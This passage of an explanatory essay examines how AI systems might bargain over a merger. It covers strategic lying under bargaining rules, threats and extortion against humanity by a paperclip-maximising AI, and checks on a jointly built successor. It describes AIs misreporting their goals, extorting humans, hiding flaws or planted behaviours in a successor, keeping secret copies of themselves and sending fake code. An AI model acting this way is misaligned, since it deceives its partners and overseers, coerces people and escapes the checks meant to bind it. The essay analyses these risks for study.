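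B can gain from different lies under other rules. Kalai's egalitarian rule equalises the parties' gains, so B can raise its share from 0.38 to 0.61 by reporting utilities half as large as its real ones. Relative utilitarianism maximises the sum of the parties' utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1. If B claims that it needs nine tenths of the resource and has no use for less, it gets nine tenths, because the total is then 1.1, compared with 1 if A gets everything. The same claim would hurt B under Nash's rule, because it leads to a lottery in which B has a 56% chance of getting nine tenths and otherwise gets nothing. That lottery is worth less to B than the third it would get by being honest.

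When there are several goods, parties can also lie about which ones they want. Sobel (1981) found in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that the result can still be reasonable when both parties lie. Some of the stable outcomes are roughly the divisions a market would produce if each party started with half of every good and traded. In Alexander's example of two regions, each suited to a different product, such a market would give each AI the region it can use best.

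Lying is riskier in a merger than in an ordinary bargain, where B collects its share and uses it as it likes. After a merger, the successor decides how to use the resource, and it pursues the goal that B reported. If B claimed that its utility equals its share and the two goals have equal weights, the successor is indifferent between all divisions, including one that leaves B with nothing. The lie is therefore safer for B if the agreement fixes shares of the resource instead of weights.

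### Deals that fall through

Private information can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with one object and a possible buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation of it. They looked for a procedure that meets four demands:

- Each party does best by reporting its valuation honestly.
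- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to subsidise the trade.
- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

They proved that no procedure can meet all four if the seller's range of valuations overlaps with the buyer's and every valuation within each range is possible. Clever haggling doesn't help, because any procedure in which the parties exaggerate is equivalent to one in which they report their true valuations and the same exaggeration is built into the rules.

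In their main example, each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. Both sides can achieve this by naming a price at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.3 will then ask for 0.45, and a buyer who values it at 0.5 will offer about 0.42, so they miss a sale that would benefit both. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the less valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total possible gain.

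The theorem doesn't apply when both sides know there is something to gain. If the seller's valuation can't be above 0.4 and the buyer's can't be below 0.5, a fixed price of 0.45 always works. Two AIs might be in this position if war is destructive enough. Suppose a war would destroy 40% of all resources and the winner would take the rest. An AI prefers a guaranteed half unless its chance of winning is above 83%. If both know neither is that strong, they can agree on equal shares without revealing anything about their weapons. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) found other exceptions when a party's wealth affects how much it would pay.

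### Lying to a merging operator

The logical merging operators keep the situations that are closest to what the parties say they believe or want, so they also give parties a reason to lie. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, give an example in which three friends plan a holiday together:

| Friend | Plans the friend would accept |
|---|---|
| Marie | A short break at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long trip to both the mountains and the seaside |
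| Alain | A short trip to the mountains or a long trip to the seaside |
| Pierre | A short break at home or a long trip to the seaside |

If the friends add up distances, the break at home, the short mountain trip and the long seaside trip tie for the best score. Marie doesn't want the seaside trip. If she hides that she would accept a long trip to both places, the seaside trip moves further from her stated wishes and drops out, leaving only plans she likes.

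When two parties merge by adding up distances, with no integrity constraint, neither gains by lying if it cares only whether the result is compatible with its position, or only whether the result falls entirely within it. With a third party or a constraint, such a party can gain by lying, unless its true position allows only one situation. A party that cares what proportion of the remaining situations suit it can gain by lying even when there are only two parties.

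Arbitration operators, which produce a middle ground by minimising the largest distance, are easier to manipulate. In the asteroid example, one system believes the asteroid contains both metals, the other believes it contains neither, and the merged result is that it contains exactly one. Suppose a constraint also states that a spacecraft can reach the asteroid. If the first system falsely reports that the asteroid is out of reach, every situation the constraint allows moves one step further from that system's stated beliefs. The result changes to "at least one metal", which is compatible with its true belief. The other system could notice this lie because it contradicts the constraint, but most lies would be harder to spot.

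Everaere and colleagues found one simple defence, which is to count only whether a situation fits each party's position, not how far off it is. Neither party can then gain by lying on any of the three measures above, but the operator can no longer produce a compromise. A party that cares how close the result comes to its position can still gain by lying under this method.

### Threats

Nash's original model took the disagreement point as fixed. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to parties that can threaten each other. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the model, each party first chooses a threat. Once both know the threats, each demands an amount of utility. They cooperate if some plan satisfies both demands, and otherwise they carry out their threats. The threats therefore determine the disagreement point that Nash's rule uses to determine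 the bargain.

An online discussion of AI mergers describes a paperclip maker with a button that can destroy half of what humanity values. Suppose humanity and the AI would have 40 units each without a merger and can share 100 units if they merge. Without the button, they get 50 each. The button lowers humanity's fallback to 20, so Nash's rule gives humanity 40 and the AI 60. Humanity then gets no more than it would have had with neither the merger nor the button.

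The threat works even if carrying it out would hurt the AI. If the AI would lose 10 of its own 40 units by pressing the button, it still gets 55 from the bargain. If humanity has a similar button, each side gets 50 again, but each would now be left with only 10 if the talks broke down.

One participant in the discussion worried that this would encourage an arms race. Another replied that the AIs wouldn't need to build weapons, because the bargain would already reflect the damage that each could do. That reply assumes that each side knows what the other could do. If they don't, each has a reason to demonstrate its strength or to bluff. Nash's theory also gives the parties a reason to acquire new threats, because one of its axioms, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, is that a party never does better with fewer threats available. In one of the paper's examples,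 a party gets 2.75 from bargaining under threat but would have got 3 if both sides had pursued their own interests without a deal.

A threat that would hurt the party making it is hard to believe unless something forces that party to carry it out. Nash assumed that threats are binding. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) extends his reasoning to parties that deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem. Two AIs that merge permanently don't have this repeated relationship, so they would need another way to commit themselves, such as rewriting their own code.

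### Bargaining or extortion?

The AIs might agree to ignore extortion when they set the disagreement point, but they would have to define it. Refusing to sell steel is normal bargaining, while building a button only to frighten the other side is extortion. One possible test for extortion is whether an AI would still do the harmful thing if the other side could not respond. The paperclip maker would not build the button in that case, because its only use is as a threat.

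Other cases are less clear. An AI that mines a forest for iron harms anyone who values the forest, but it would want the iron even if nobody cared about the forest. It could also choose that forest over an equally good site because the other side will make concessions to save it. To tell whether it did, the other side would have to know the AI's motives and what it would have done otherwise, and the AI can lie about both.

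A party can also adopt a policy of never giving in to extortion. If the paperclip maker knows this beforehand, it gains nothing from building the button. But if it doesn't know about the policy or doesn't believe it, it may press the button, and humanity will lose half of what it values.

The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. When principals use representatives to negotiate or compete for them, the principals change the representatives' instructions so that, however the encounter goes, neither principal is worse off than under the old instructions. The principals don't need to predict how the representatives will behave or agree on a fair outcome.

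For example, humanity and the paperclip maker could agree that if the talks fail, the AI will destroy only 5 units of what humanity values instead of 20. Humanity's negotiator has to treat this smaller loss as it would have treated the larger one, so the AI loses no leverage. If the talks succeed, the division is still 60 to 40. If they fail, humanity keeps 35 units instead of 20, and the AI is no worse off. This makes extortion less destructive without reducing what the AI gains from it. The AI also has to be sure that humanity's negotiator will react in the agreed way.

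### Proving goals and inspecting the successor

The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states go to war mainly because they have private information or can't make binding promises. Two AIs could solve the second problem by building a successor together. Both can watch its construction, test it in a sealed environment and transfer their resources only when they are satisfied. They can do this in small instalments, so that neither gains much by holding back its share.

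Inspecting the successor works only if both AIs can understand it. If it is a neural network, they can read every weight without knowing which goals it will pursue. An AI that is better at designing networks might hide a flaw that the other can't find. It might also keep a secret copy of itself outside the merger. The deal is binding only if neither original AI survives to break it, and proving that no copy exists is much harder than inspecting a successor.

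Inspecting the successor also doesn't reveal whether the parents told the truth about their own goals. An AI could offer its source code as proof, but a common objection is that it can send fake code, and the other AI can't easily check which code is running. A successor avoids this problem because both AIs see it being built, so they can be more confident that it will follow the agreement, even if one of them lied to get better terms.

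Secrets about military strength are especially hard to verify. An AI with a hidden weapon may deserve a larger share under Nash's rule, but revealing the weapon could let the other side counter it. Someone in the online discussion suggested that the other side could commit to giving up more if a check confirmed the advantage. Critics replied that even mentioning a secret weapon reveals some information, and that the other side might have to reveal its own code to prove its commitment was real. A neutral arbiter could inspect both AIs, but it would need control of their resources to prevent cheating, so the AIs would need something close to a merged system before they could start negotiating one.

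### Minimums, limits and separate spheres

The parents can protect themselves against some surprises by guaranteeing each goal a minimum. For example, a successor whose weighted sum favours paperclips might put all 100 tonnes of steel into them, but if the agreement reserves at least 30 tonnes for staples, it can use at most 70 for paperclips.

A guaranteed minimum can become impossible to meet when circumstances change. If each goal is guaranteed 30 tonnes and the successor finds only 50, it can't meet both. The parents must also decide whether the guarantee has absolute priority. If it does, the successor may use almost all its resources to reduce a tiny risk of breaking it. If it doesn't, a big enough gain for the other goal can justify breaking it. Minimums also give each party a reason to exaggerate its needs, as B does when it claims to need nine tenths of the resource.

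The parties could also put some actions off limits, such as killing people, whatever either side offers in return. If the disagreement point is fixed, Nash's rule gives the same bargain when the limits exclude only outcomes the parties wouldn't have chosen. But a limit on threats can change the bargain even if neither party would have carried them out. Banning the button would restore the 50-50 split, so the paperclip maker has a reason to reject the ban. Human principals can insist on such limits only while they have power over the AIs. They also have to put the limits into words, and a capable successor might find a way to cause the same harm without breaking the rule as written.

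The AIs could instead stay separate and divide the territory, as they do in the later scenario from the AI Futures Project, where Consensus-1 only enforces a division of space. Each AI keeps its own beliefs and goals, so they don't have to agree on a unit of utility or combine their probabilities. They may also lose little by not merging. In Alexander's example, if each AI takes the region that suits its product, both make 10 units, as they would after a merger.

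However, both AIs survive and keep their own resources, so either may later rearm or make new threats. An arbiter strong enough to stop them is also dangerous if its goals are wrong. Separate territories also don't satisfy a party that cares about what happens everywhere. For example, someone who objects to cruelty to animals will still object if it happens across the border.

### Checking a merged network

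When an engineer averages two networks, the parties can agree on the procedure and check the result. They can first scale the two task vectors to the same size, so that a party can't gain influence just by training its network longer.

Equal size doesn't guarantee equal influence, since some skills are easier to damage than others. A party might also get around the scaling by concentrating its changes in fewer weights, which would make each change larger and more likely to prevail under TIES.

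The parties should also test the merged network for specific behaviours as well as general ones, because bad medical advice outlasted broad misalignment in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments. Each party could supply tests for what it cares about and accept the merger only if the network beats a coin toss between the parents on every test. But testers can only look for behaviours they think of, and a party that planted a harmful behaviour would not suggest a test for it.

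The parties can also check whether the engineer used the agreed proportions. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that estimates those proportions from a sample of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It always samples the same positions, so it can compare models directly.

Suppose each model had only two weights. One parent changed the base model's weights by 0.03 and 0, and the other by −0.01 and 0.02. If the merged network's changes are 0.014 and 0.008, it must contain 60% of the first parent and 40% of the second. The tool does this with hundreds of thousands of weights and finds the proportions that fit best. It requires the proportions to add up to one, which lets it compare the parents' changes instead of their full weights. Models with the same base have nearly identical full weights,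 so comparing those would reveal little about the proportions.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on merges with published recipes. One merge combined three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, using TIES with random deletion of changes. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Another merge used proportions that varied from layer to layer, and the estimates correlated with the published values at 0.999 for the attention layers and 0.970 for the other main layers. In a separate test, the tool correctly identified the parent of all 13 models and reported no matches among 107 mismatched pairs.

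Even exact proportions wouldn't show how much influence each parent has. The tool can estimate those proportions only if it has a list of possible parents. When the list for one model included its grandparents but not its real parent, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent, which reflected the model's ancestry rather than how it was made. The tool also did not confirm that the three-model merge was a merge, partly because two of the parents were so similar, even though its estimates were accurate. Deliberately rearranging a network's units can defeat the direct comparisons. The tool also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new network to imitate another's outputs, because the new network doesn't inherit any weights.
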